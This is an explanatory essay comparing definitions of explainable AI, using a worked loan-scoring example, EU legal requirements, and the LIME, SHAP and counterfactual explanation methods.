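# What makes an AI system explainable, and whether explanation must be interactive

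## What explaining an AI system involves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, trace this decades-old aim to early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical advice program, and remark that this work never settled what an explanation was. Interest has since revived because many current systems use machine learning. Instead of writing rules, engineers run a procedure that fits a model to data, and the model can be too complex even for specialists to follow.

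Researchers still disagree about when a system counts as explainable. Some require only that somebody can explain it. Others require that the system explain itself, that the person who wanted an explanation end up understanding, or that the system and the person work towards that understanding through an exchange. The disagreement is easiest to follow with a system simple enough to compute by hand.

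### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores loan applicants with the following formula, counting income and debt in tens of thousands:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in job

The lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 2 and one year in her job. She scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

Suppose an applicant turned down by a scoring system wants to know why. She is the explainee (some authors write "addressee"). The explainer is whoever or whatever answers her, which might be a clerk, a program that composes refusal letters or the scoring system itself. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining. Here it is a single decision, but it could also be how the whole formula works. An explanation is what the explainer tells her, such as "your debt took six points off your score".

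An AI system can be explained by a separate system. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a man who abandons a smart coffee machine after several failed orders. He later gets a message from his smart-home app saying that the machine was still cleaning itself. Similarly, a bank could buy its scoring model from one company and the software that writes letters explaining the scores from another.

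According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), people need an explanation when they don't understand something, and the same thing can have many explanations. The refusal, for example, has at least three good explanations. The applicant fell two points short, and she would have passed with 10,000 more income, about 6,700 less debt, or two more years in the job.

Which of these she should hear depends on what she is comparing her case with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review that draws on a survey of more than 250 social-science publications, reports that people ask why something happened rather than something else they had expected. Suppose a colleague with the same salary and starting date owed 10,000 and got the loan, with a score of 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. If the applicant is asking why the lender approved him and not her, the difference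 in their debts fully answers her question, and a remark about her income would be true but irrelevant.

### Who wants what explained

Other people with a stake in the same formula would ask different questions. The loan officer has to decide whether to endorse the score. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which introduced an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, suggest showing the officer earlier applicants who resemble the current one. The toolkit's online demonstration, shown in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), also includes how those applicants' loans turned out.

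*Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, argues that comparing a refused applicant with another person the lender turned down may help an AI scientist validate the model but hardly helps the applicant. Users can understand specific factors, such as an unstable job, a low income or current debt, and the applicant can do something about at least some of them.

An auditor needs to know how the formula treats all applicants, for instance whether the points for years in the job put younger applicants at an unlawful disadvantage. An explanation of one refusal will not show her this, and a summary of the whole model may not either. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) analyses a regulator who oversees a lender's credit model using an explanation of it. Both parties do best when the explanation focuses on the aspects of the model that matter for aligning their preferences,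 and less well when it focuses on the inputs that best summarise the model on average.

The developer wants to know where the weights 2, −3 and 1 came from, and which applicants the score predicts badly for. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), data scientists in industry say in interviews that they think about interpretability before a model exists, while they are still working on its inputs.

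Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort such people into six roles. Their own loan example includes an easily forgotten group, past applicants whose records were used to train the model. They also point out that interests conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the score will game it. With a weight of −3 on debt, an applicant could pay off a credit card with an undeclared loan from a relative and gain points without owing any less.

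### Three senses of "explanation"

The word "explanation" covers the information that someone gives, the act of giving it, and the understanding that results. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a loan and posts her a letter with the formula it used and her three numbers. The letter contains information, and posting it was an act of explaining. She may still not understand the refusal, because she may be unable to work through the formula or may never have opened the envelope. She could also come to understand the refusal without any letter, by comparing her case with those of other applicants until she spotted the pattern.

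People can misunderstand even an accurate explanation. A letter that reads only "income too low" is accurate if the applicant would have got the loan with another 10,000 in income. But she may conclude from it that her debt did no harm, when it lowered her score by six points. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) allows that an explanation, whatever its quality, can leave a false impression of understanding or no understanding at all.

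Authors attach the word "explanation" to different parts of this sequence. Tomsett and colleagues use it for the information itself, and call what the recipient gains from it an "interpretation". *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) counts any sequence of observations as an explanation if it leaves the explainee with a better understanding of the explanandum. A letter that baffles the applicant is therefore an explanation only under the first definition. To check a vendor's claim that its product "provides explanations", one would look for the letters under the first definition, but under the second one would have to test their readers' understanding.

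Miller instead divides explanation into three parts: a cognitive process, in which the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them; the product of that process; and the social process of passing it on. For the loan, a program could easily print the contributions of +8, −6 and +1. Miller would not necessarily call that printout an explanation, because he thinks it unreasonable to expect lay users to interpret a chain of causes for most AI models, however the program presents it. He also thinks that finding the causes is, in many cases, the easiest part of explaining. That is true of the lending formula, but it is harder to believe of the many machine-learning techniques that, according to Arya and colleagues, even experts in the field cannot easily explain.

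### Interpretable models and explained models

The lending formula is interpretable because anyone with school arithmetic can inspect it and follow how three numbers become a decision. The applicant may still not have received an explanation. If the lender's letter contains only the word "refused", she knows no more than if an impenetrable system had produced her score. There are signs of the same gap in real lending. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports that staff at one bank told interviewers that automated explanations for loan applicants were possible "in principle" because their models were highly interpretable, which does not establish that applicants were receiving them.

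An applicant can also receive an explanation of a model that no one can follow by inspection. If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, nobody can read its thousands or millions of numerical weights as reasons. A separate method may still produce a post hoc explanation, such as an estimate of how much each input pushed the result up or down. But the applicant has to hope that this explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what produced her refusal. There is still a reason to accept complex models. In the analysis in *Unpacking the Black Box*, restricting the lender to a very simple model made its predictions considerably worse and reduced disparate impact (the difference in outcomes between groups of applicants) by only 1.0 percentage points.

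Much of the literature does not distinguish interpretability from explainability. Miller equates the two terms, and Arya and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the corresponding adjectives "fairly interchangeably". In *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, Clinciu and Hastie (2019) collected such usages and warned against them, arguing that interpreting a model and explaining why a system behaves as it does are fundamentally different activities.

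Authors who distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability" disagree about which is which. Tomsett and colleagues define explainability as the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as what a person gains from that clarification and can use. Rosenfeld and Richardson nearly reverse these definitions, using "explainability" for the understanding that the user reaches and "interpretability" to describe the system's logic.

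### Where the definitions divide

Definitions of explainability differ not only in wording but also on who must be able to explain the system, whether a particular user's understanding counts, and whether the explanation must be interactive.

The lending formula only returns a number. Any clerk with a calculator can explain how it produced that number, so the system is explainable if the definition allows someone or something else to do the explaining. If the system has to explain itself, the lender must build another part, such as one that turns the three terms into sentences.

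Suppose the lender builds a tool to explain the system's decisions, and the applicant cannot follow the sentences it produces. Rosenfeld and Richardson think two users will likely understand the same information differently. One could say that the system is explainable to the loan officer but not to the applicant, that it is explainable as long as a typical applicant would follow the explanation, or that her difficulty is a fact about her and doesn't affect whether the system is explainable.

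The applicant may also want to ask questions. Arya and colleagues distinguish a static explanation, which does not change in response to the recipient, from an interactive one, which lets her explore further or request another kind of explanation until she is satisfied. Their toolkit, like much of the work up to 2019, concentrated on static explanations. A letter cannot answer "what if I paid off half of what I owe?", but a clerk can redo the sum, 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, and tell her that she would pass. Exchanges like this are central for researchers who regard explaining as co-construction, in which both sides settle what needs explaining and build the understanding together. They are arguably unnecessary with this formula, since an applicant who has it can redo the sum herself, but she could not do that with a model that nobody can compute by hand.

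### What hangs on the answers

An engineer cannot test for the requirement "the system must be explainable" until someone has settled these points. Leue and colleagues note that both the EU's AI Act and an IEEE standard on transparency call for explainability, and they see uniform terminology as a step towards certifying and auditing systems. Buyers need these points settled too. A bank that orders an "explainable" scoring model might receive a readable formula or a charting tool for its analysts, and the charting tool will not help much when a refused applicant complains.

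*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, resembles the lending example. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because a credit-assessment company had automatically scored her as a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how her score was produced. An expert appointed by a later court thought the company owed her, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned her on each factor.

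The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation must enable the recipient to understand and challenge the decision. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles instead of disclosure of the algorithm. A lender that sent an applicant only a formula she could not read would probably not meet this standard.

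The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Austria's social affairs ministry lists credit scoring among its consumer examples (Sozialministerium, 2025). The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The wording doesn't require the scoring system itself to generate it, so a lender could presumably have a well-briefed clerk explain the decision.

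## How definitions of explainability differ

Several groups of software engineers have defined explainability as a relation rather than a property of the system alone. A system is explainable to somebody, in some respect, by some explainer, and a claim that it is explainable is incomplete until it specifies all three.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, by Dimitri Bohlender and Maximilian Köhl, illustrates this with a car's navigation system. The system directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because it has received a message about an accident in between. An engineer could find the reason for the detour in the message log, but the average driver could not and would need something like a symbol on the map where the accident happened. If the system provides only the log, the detour is explainable to engineers but not to drivers.

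### Five definitions and their slots

Bohlender and Köhl first define explanations. They count a text, a map or a recording as an explanation for a target group if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand what is being explained. A system is explainable if some means can produce such an explanation. Because the definition only considers representative members, a map can still explain a detour to drivers even if one driver has never learned to read maps.

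In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) treat explainability as a quality that engineers can require of a system, like security or speed. Leue and colleagues restate their definition as follows: a system is explainable if something can produce, in a given context, an explanation that makes what is being explained understandable in a given respect. The context matters because people can follow explanations at a desk that would be too complicated to use at a road junction.

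Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that several definitions complement one another, and wrote a template that each project can adjust. Under the template, an aspect of a system is explainable to an addressee in a given context if some entity can give the addressee information that enables them to understand it. The aspects they found in the literature include a model's parameters, its accuracy, the criteria behind a decision and the information the system has about its user. A lender's system could therefore be explainable to applicants in its decisions but not in its error rate.

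*A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a hospital robot that competes with a nurse for the same medical kit. If the nurse knows how speed, starting position and battery charge affect who gets the kit, she can give up when she has no chance of getting it first and do something more urgent. The explanation has to make the outcome "interpretable" to her. The framework has four levels of explainability. A system at the lowest level ignores anything that might need explaining, and one at the second level recognises the need and collects data. The third level adds explanations of particular situations, and the fourth adds explanations of how changes in the circumstances affect the outcome on average.

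As Leue and colleagues restate it, the definition in Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff's *Explainability Engineering Challenges* (2024) also includes the goal of the explanation. For example, a lender's letter meant to help an applicant qualify next year should mention things she can change, but one meant to show that the lender followed its own rules need not.

Leue and colleagues compared these four definitions in August 2026 and combined them. They kept the goal, required only that an explanation contribute to understanding, and gave the explaining system and the explained system separate places in the definition. Near the end of the paper, they tightened their definition of an explanation, so the table has two rows for them.

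| Definition | What is explained | Explainer | Explainee | Context and goal | What the explanation must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | An explanandum, in a given respect | A means able to produce explanations | Any representative of a target group | One context | Make the explainee understand |
| Chazette and colleagues | An aspect of the system | An entity | An addressee | One context | Enable the addressee to understand |
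| Bersani and colleagues | An explanandum | A means, inside or outside the system | A target group | One context | Make the explanandum interpretable |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | An explanandum | A means | A target group | One context and a goal | Make the explanandum understandable |
| Leue and colleagues, first version | An explanandum of a system | A system with a means, possibly a different system | A representative of a target group | Two contexts and a goal | Contribute to understanding |
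| Leue and colleagues, final version | As above | As above | As above | As above | Contribute measurably, with provably correct information |

### How much understanding an explanation must produce

A refused applicant might receive a letter that reads only "your debt took six points off your score". She learns something true and relevant, but not that she missed the cut-off by two points, or that a higher income would have made up for the debt. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make any representative of the group understand, so by their standard the letter probably fails to explain the refusal. It easily meets the standard of Leue and colleagues, who require only a contribution to understanding, a phrase they take from Chazette's 2023 dissertation.

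They chose the weaker wording because one piece of information is seldom enough. People usually explain things by passing information back and forth until the explainee has what she needs. For example, a lender might answer an applicant's questions one at a time, in four letters. Under the stricter wording, only the four letters together would be an explanation.

A definition that requires only some contribution to understanding is too broad, because almost any relevant information contributes. "We refused you because of your score" is mildly informative to an applicant who suspected that the lender disliked her postcode, and a vendor could call nearly any system explainable on that basis. Leue and colleagues' final version requires a measurable contribution but sets no minimum, so a tiny gain would qualify if a large enough trial detected it.

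Bersani and colleagues do require explanations to reach a minimum quality, which the stakeholder chooses. In their example, the nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the average has to exceed a threshold such as 4. This measures what the nurse thinks of the explanations, not whether she understands the robot. Bohlender and Köhl explicitly rule out the mere feeling of having understood. They suggest looking at what people can do afterwards, such as finding and fixing a bug, but add that an engineer who is given the fix may apply it without understanding the bug. In the loan example, one could ask applicants to predict the lender's decision on cases that the letter did not mention.

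The EU's AI Act doesn't set a threshold either. Walke and colleagues (2023), cited by Leue and colleagues, found its provisions so abstract that specific metrics are hard to derive from them.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines explainability as any action or procedure by which a model is meant to clarify its internal functions. A scoring model that printed a chart with every refusal would meet this definition even if no applicant understood the chart. Leue and colleagues say they will follow the survey's terminology, but they define explainability as the ability to provide information that helps a human understand a system. The difference matters a great deal for testing, because their definition requires the explanation to succeed, while the survey's requires only an attempt.

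### Being able to explain and having explained

Most of these definitions concern what an explainer can do. Bohlender and Köhl say that somebody or something must be able to produce an explanation, so it isn't enough for one to exist in theory. But the explanation doesn't have to be produced. If a lender employed a clerk who could explain every refusal, its system would be explainable even if she never explained one.

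Bohlender and Köhl anticipated this objection. They concede that one might want the means to produce an explanation on demand, but leave the problem for a later version with contexts. Contexts solve part of it. If the context is "an applicant telephones during office hours", a lender with nobody to take the call fails. But if a clerk takes the call and company policy forbids her to explain, the result depends on whether "able" includes "allowed", which none of the five definitions settles.

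Chazette and colleagues refer to an entity that enables understanding "by giving" information. This more naturally means that the entity would enable the applicant to understand if it gave her the information. It could also mean that the entity must actually give it, since applicants learn nothing from information that stays with the lender, but then a system would become explainable only when the first explanation arrived.

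*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which concerns the AI Act when it was still a proposal, defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". This makes it a property of the information rather than the system. Under this definition, the lending formula is explainable even if no one can see it. The paper also distinguishes explainability from explaining wherever explaining is a pragmatic act, roughly one that depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

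The ability to explain a system still matters, because a policy of openness won't help if nobody can explain it. But a contract that only requires an "explainable" system doesn't guarantee that anyone will explain it to customers. A bank that wants its customers to receive explanations should make delivery a separate requirement in the contract, with a deadline.

### Whether an incorrect explanation counts

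A clerk might send every refused applicant the same letter, saying "You have not been in your job long enough." The applicant in the lending example would have passed with two more years in her job, so the letter happens to be true for her. Has the clerk explained the refusal?

Bohlender and Köhl's answer is no. They use "information" in a sense that excludes misinformation and requires a causal connection to what the information is about. A map carries information about the streets because it would look different if the streets ran differently. The clerk's letter would read the same whatever the applicant's score was made of, so it carries no information about her refusal, even if what it says happens to be true. Their definition doesn't contain the word "correct", but "information" implies correctness, and so does "understand", since someone with a false account of the refusal does not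 understand it.

Leue and colleagues explicitly require explanations to be correct. The idea goes back to Schwammberger (2024), one of the three authors, who wants systems engineers to derive verifiably correct explanations from system specifications and social scientists to make sure the explanations suit their recipients. Leue (2025), in *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, had collected 77 requirements for self-explaining systems from the literature. The 2026 paper distils nine general ones, including that an explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, and tries them out on two traffic scenarios. In one, the driver of an emergency vehicle can't see what is happening at a junction and asks a traffic-management system how to get through quickly and safely. The driver's need for a correct answer is a good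 reason to demand correctness, but two scenarios are weak support for a general definition, and the authors list the small number of cases among their limitations.

Their final definition requires an explanation to be information that is provably correct and that measurably helps a representative of the target group understand what is being explained (the explanandum), given a context and a goal. The definition of an explainable system is unchanged, but both conditions now apply to it too, so a system that can only produce unproven explanations no longer counts as explainable.

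Leue and colleagues undercut this a little in their conclusion, where they write that the added requirements are not necessary for explanations, and that they include them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. But an undesirable explanation can still be an explanation, just as faulty brakes are still brakes. Under the final definition, an auditor who found that a lender's letters were false would have to report that the lender had sent no explanations, rather than incorrect ones. The paper's separate requirement of "explanation goodness", which combines correctness with measurable help, also becomes redundant, because anything that lacks it already doesn't count as an explanation.

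Some statements are easier to prove than others. The lender can use the formula to prove that the applicant's debt lowered her score by six points. If the lender used a neural network instead, it could still prove that the network would have passed her if her income were 10,000 higher, by running the network again with that figure. It would be much harder to prove that an estimate of how much her income mattered was accurate.

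The context is harder still, and Leue and colleagues admit that models of it are never completely correct, because they idealise. In the lending example, the explanation that 10,000 more in income would have got the applicant her loan is correct about the formula, but it is bad advice if she can only earn that much by changing employer. Her years in the job would then drop to zero and her score would be 10 − 6 + 0 = 4, which is another refusal.

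### Whether the explainer can be a different system

Leue and colleagues say their definition differs from all existing ones because it allows the system that explains to be different from the system it explains. Earlier papers show that this feature is not new.

In 2019, Bohlender and Köhl already allowed the means to be another system, the system itself or a human expert. One of their examples is a printed manual written by engineers. They treat a self-explainable system as a special case in which the system is itself the means. Bersani and colleagues also say that a domain expert or an external system may provide the means, and they call a system self-explainable only if the means is part of it. Leue and colleagues' summary of these definitions keeps the word "means" but omits where the means may come from, which may be why they overlooked this.

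Chazette and colleagues are a less clear case. The word "entity" in their definition would cover a clerk, a consultant or another program, but their 2021 commentary describes explainers as a system or specific parts of one. Their longer article, *Explainable software systems* (2022), says that an explainer could also be an external mediator. In its example, a diagnostic system shows a patient findings that he can't interpret, and his physician explains them. Chazette and colleagues accept that their definition makes this system explainable. But because they are interested in systems that explain themselves to the end user, they would call it explainable only if it was meant for physicians. A system meant for patients would have to explain its findings without the physician. The definition therefore already allowed a separate explainer before 2026.

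The second context does seem to be new. The smart coffee machine refuses an order at one time and place, and the phone app explains the refusal at another. Having two contexts lets Leue and colleagues define whether an explanation comes before, during or after the event. They call an explanation after the event "post hoc", a term that usually refers to a separate method applied to a finished model. If the lending program printed its own three terms a week after the decision, that explanation would be post hoc in their sense but not in the usual one.

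The new notation also makes it unclear which system is explainable. In Leue and colleagues' proposition on explainable systems, the explaining system has the ability to explain, so the coffee machine's app would seem to be the "explainable system". Elsewhere they require the explained system, here the coffee machine, to be explainable. A buyer who read the definition literally could certify the wrong product. The older wording, in which a system is explainable by some means, avoids this problem.

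The newest definition, from Leue and colleagues, may allow fewer kinds of explainer than Bohlender and Köhl's from 2019. Leue and colleagues define a system as a collection of components organised to accomplish something. A bank with a clerk in it might be such a system, but a knowledgeable friend of the applicant hardly is. Bohlender and Köhl would let the friend explain if she knew enough.

### Doran, Schulz and Besold's four kinds of system

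In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) sorted systems into kinds. They had searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for words like "explain" and looked at the words nearby. In cognitive science these included "participant" and "task", while in the machine-learning fields they were about models and data. They also noticed that authors sometimes wanted to know how a system works inside, and sometimes how it got from a particular input to its output.

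An opaque system gives its user no information about how it turns inputs into outputs. This may be because nobody can follow its workings, or because a company licenses the system to others and keeps the workings secret. The user of an interpretable system can see and understand its mathematics, for example by comparing the weights in a regression.

A comprehensible system outputs symbols along with its result, usually words or pictures, and the user works out how they relate to the result. An image classifier might label a photograph "factory" and list the objects it found in it. The classifier's inner workings can stay opaque. Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who tells patients about the main indicators in their test results and can explain the technical steps to a colleague. They treat comprehensibility as a matter of degree, since some users need more help than others.

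Doran and colleagues think that both interpretable and comprehensible systems fall short because users still have to put the explanation together, and two users may put together different ones. A "truly explainable" system would construct the explanation itself. They propose adding a reasoning engine that combines the symbols the system outputs with background knowledge to derive a line of argument.

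Doran and colleagues require the system itself to be the explainer. That makes "truly explainable" much more demanding than "explainable" in Bohlender and Köhl's sense, which a manual can satisfy. They are less demanding about correctness. A knowledge base which records that factories contain conveyor belts can support the label "factory" with a good argument, even if the classifier relied on the colour of the walls. Doran and colleagues want explanations to express the machine's own rationale, but nothing in the design they sketch guarantees this.

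### The lending formula under each definition

The definitions are easier to compare using a single case. In each arrangement below, the scoring program returns only a number, and the explainee is a typical applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her.

In the first arrangement, the lender publishes the formula and the cut-off on its website and offers no other help. In the second, it keeps the formula secret, sends letters containing only the word "refused" and forbids its staff to say more. In the third, the formula is still secret, but the lender shares it with an outside company, whose program writes to tell each applicant what she could have changed to pass.

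| Definition | Formula published | Formula secret | Outside company explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Explainable, if the page or a helper can make a typical applicant understand | Depends on whether a silenced clerk is "able" to explain | Explainable, if the letter makes a typical applicant understand |
| Chazette and colleagues | Explainable by the wording, but not if the system must explain itself | Same doubt | Explainable by the wording, but not if the system must explain itself |
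| Bersani and colleagues | Explainable, but not self-explainable | Same doubt | Explainable, but not self-explainable |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | Explainable, if the page serves the chosen goal | Same doubt | Explainable, if the letter serves the chosen goal |
| Leue and colleagues, final version | Explainable, if the page measurably helps | Same doubt | Explainable, if the letter is provably correct and measurably helps |
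| Doran and colleagues | Interpretable | Opaque | Scoring program opaque; program and letters together may be comprehensible or truly explainable |

Publishing the formula causes the least disagreement, since only those who want the system to explain itself have reason to object. If typical applicants could not use the formula, the system would still be explainable under Köhl and colleagues' definition as long as a clerk could walk them through it. Under Doran and colleagues' definition, it would be interpretable for some users but not for others.

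Doran and colleagues give the clearest answer when the formula is secret, because they include undisclosed proprietary systems among their examples of opacity. But the lender's own analysts can interpret the same formula, so "opaque" must also be defined relative to the person receiving the explanation. To apply any of the other definitions, we must decide whether a clerk who is not allowed to speak is able to explain.

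A lender can explain a decision to some extent while keeping its scoring rule secret. It could tell the applicant that 10,000 more income would have been enough without disclosing the weights. But it should be careful about adding alternatives, because they can reveal the rule. Suppose the lender also tells her that about 6,700 less debt would have been enough, or two more years in the job. Each of these changes closes the same gap, so if she knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can infer that the weights for income, debt and years are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1. If she counts one point per year, her total is 3 and the gap is 2, so the cut-off must be 5, and she now has the whole rule. Bohlender and Köhl mention security policies that forbid an explanation from leaking specific information, and Chazette and colleagues list trade secrets among the things that explainability can damage.

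In the case of the outside company, how the system is classified depends largely on where one draws its boundary. If the lender buys the letter-writing program and installs it as a component, Bersani and colleagues would call the enlarged system self-explainable, although the applicant receives the same letter. Chazette and colleagues let whoever applies their definition draw this boundary.

How the outsider gained her knowledge also matters. The outsider could be a debt adviser instead of the company. She has never seen the formula, but she has handled hundreds of refusals and noticed that people with large debts tend to fail. She tells the applicant that her debt counted against her, which is true and helpful. This might well count as an explanation under Leue and colleagues' first version, but it doesn't under their final one, because she can't derive it from a provably correct model.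 Bohlender and Köhl fall somewhere in between. They suppose that a reliable explainer needs deep access to the system's internals, which the adviser lacks. But she would probably never have noticed the pattern if the formula had ignored debt, so what she says carries some information about the formula.

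## Explaining a system from outside

A debt adviser who has handled hundreds of refusals explains the scoring system from outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Much of the software that explains complex models does the same, but it can also run the model on selected inputs, thousands of times if necessary. Neither approach requires seeing or understanding the model's inner workings.

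### Local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network and wants to explain the applicant's refusal. The software goes through these steps:

1. It makes several thousand variants of her application, changing her income, debt and years in the job at random.
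2. It runs the network on each variant and records the score.
3. It weights each variant by how close it is to her real application.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the scores as well as possible, above all for the closest variants.
5. It reports the weights of this simple model, the surrogate, as the explanation.

For text, the variants are copies of the document with words deleted at random; for images, they are copies with patches greyed out. The method searches for the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses.

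If the lender ran this on its old formula, it would get back the weights 2, −3 and 1, because the formula is already a weighted sum. A network's surrogate is accurate only for inputs close to the applicant's, so someone with twice her income might get quite different weights.

Surrogates can expose faults that accuracy figures hide. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on its test messages. LIME showed that it had classified one message by words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that if a model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum. The software can at least measure the surrogate's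 fit and report it to the user.

### Shapley attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only those inputs. The fraction weights the terms so that φᵢ is the average change in expected output from learning i, over every order in which one could learn the inputs.

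Suppose that the lender's average applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 1 and three years in the job, and that these inputs vary independently. Someone who knew nothing about the refused applicant would expect a score of 10 − 3 + 3 = 10. The table shows how learning that her debt is 2 changes this expectation.

| Already known | Weight | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
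| Nothing | 1/3 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Income | 1/6 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Years in job | 1/6 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Income and years | 1/3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

Debt therefore contributes −3. The same calculation gives 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for income and 1 − 3 = −2 for years in the job. The three contributions add up to −7, which is the whole difference between the average score of 10 and her score of 3.

These numbers differ from the +8, −6 and +1 that come directly from the formula. Her income added eight points compared with zero, but lowered her score by two compared with the average applicant. Both figures are correct, but a letter telling her "your income counted against you" should mention the comparison with other applicants, because the statement is true only in that sense.

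The order in which the inputs are learned doesn't matter when the software explains the score, but it does when the software explains the decision. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the average stands in for any figure not yet known. Any two of the applicant's figures still leave her with at least 5 points, so she passes until the last figure comes in. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so its average contribution is −1/3. Debt lowered her score the most, but debt, income and years in the job contributed equally to the refusal.

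Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions sum to the model's output, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before. The lender still has to choose what to compare the applicant with, and all three numbers would probably change if it used only approved applicants for the average. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because three inputs form 8 sets and thirty form over a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

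### Counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people the values that led to a result, and other values that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. For example, the applicant would have got her loan if her income had been 10,000 higher, because with an income of 5 she would score 10 − 6 + 1 = 5.

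Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have been enough. But "smallest" depends on how one compares 10,000 in income with two years of waiting. Changes can also be combined, so that with 5,000 more income and about 3,300 less debt, the applicant would have scored 9 − 5 + 1 = 5. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open. They think that several different counterfactuals may often help more than the closest one, and that their relevance depends partly on what the person can change. Software that ignores this limit may produce advice that nobody can follow, such as the explanation in Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) that begins "Had you been 200 years old".

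Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change. Counterfactuals are best for finding out what to change. They also help people contest a decision based on a mistake in the data. If the lender had recorded an income of 4 for someone who earns 5, the counterfactual would show her that the lender refused her the loan because of the mistake. It would help her much less if she wanted to argue that the weight given to years in the job is unfair to young people.

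### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Surrogates, attributions and counterfactuals are generally post hoc in the usual sense, meaning that the method is applied to an existing model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) uses the term this way. Leue and colleagues instead use it for any explanation given after the event. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) mixes the two meanings. It describes post hoc explanations as "generated after the model has made a decision", and then gives their ability to work on an existing model as their major advantage.

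An explanation can be post hoc by method, by timing, or both. A lender could run SHAP on its network and publish the average contributions before anyone applies, which would be post hoc only by method. A self-explaining system, like the lending program that prints its own three terms, is post hoc only by timing if it prints them a week late. Faithfulness depends mainly on the method, because a delay doesn't make the three terms less accurate, and sending a poor reconstruction with the decision doesn't make it more accurate.

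"Self-explaining" is also ambiguous. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a synonym for "intrinsically interpretable". In that usage, the lending formula might count as self-explaining, although it returns only a number.

### How outside explanations go wrong

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula, but gives a point for each year at the applicant's current address instead of each year in her job. Both lenders use explanation software that samples real applicants similar to her. In this town, all of those people moved house when they started their jobs, so the two formulas give the same score in every sampled case. Since the software uses only the sampled cases and their scores, it must produce the same surrogate for both lenders. The resulting explanation might be that staying in her job will help, but at the second lender she would lose all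 her points for stability if she moved house, even if she kept her job.

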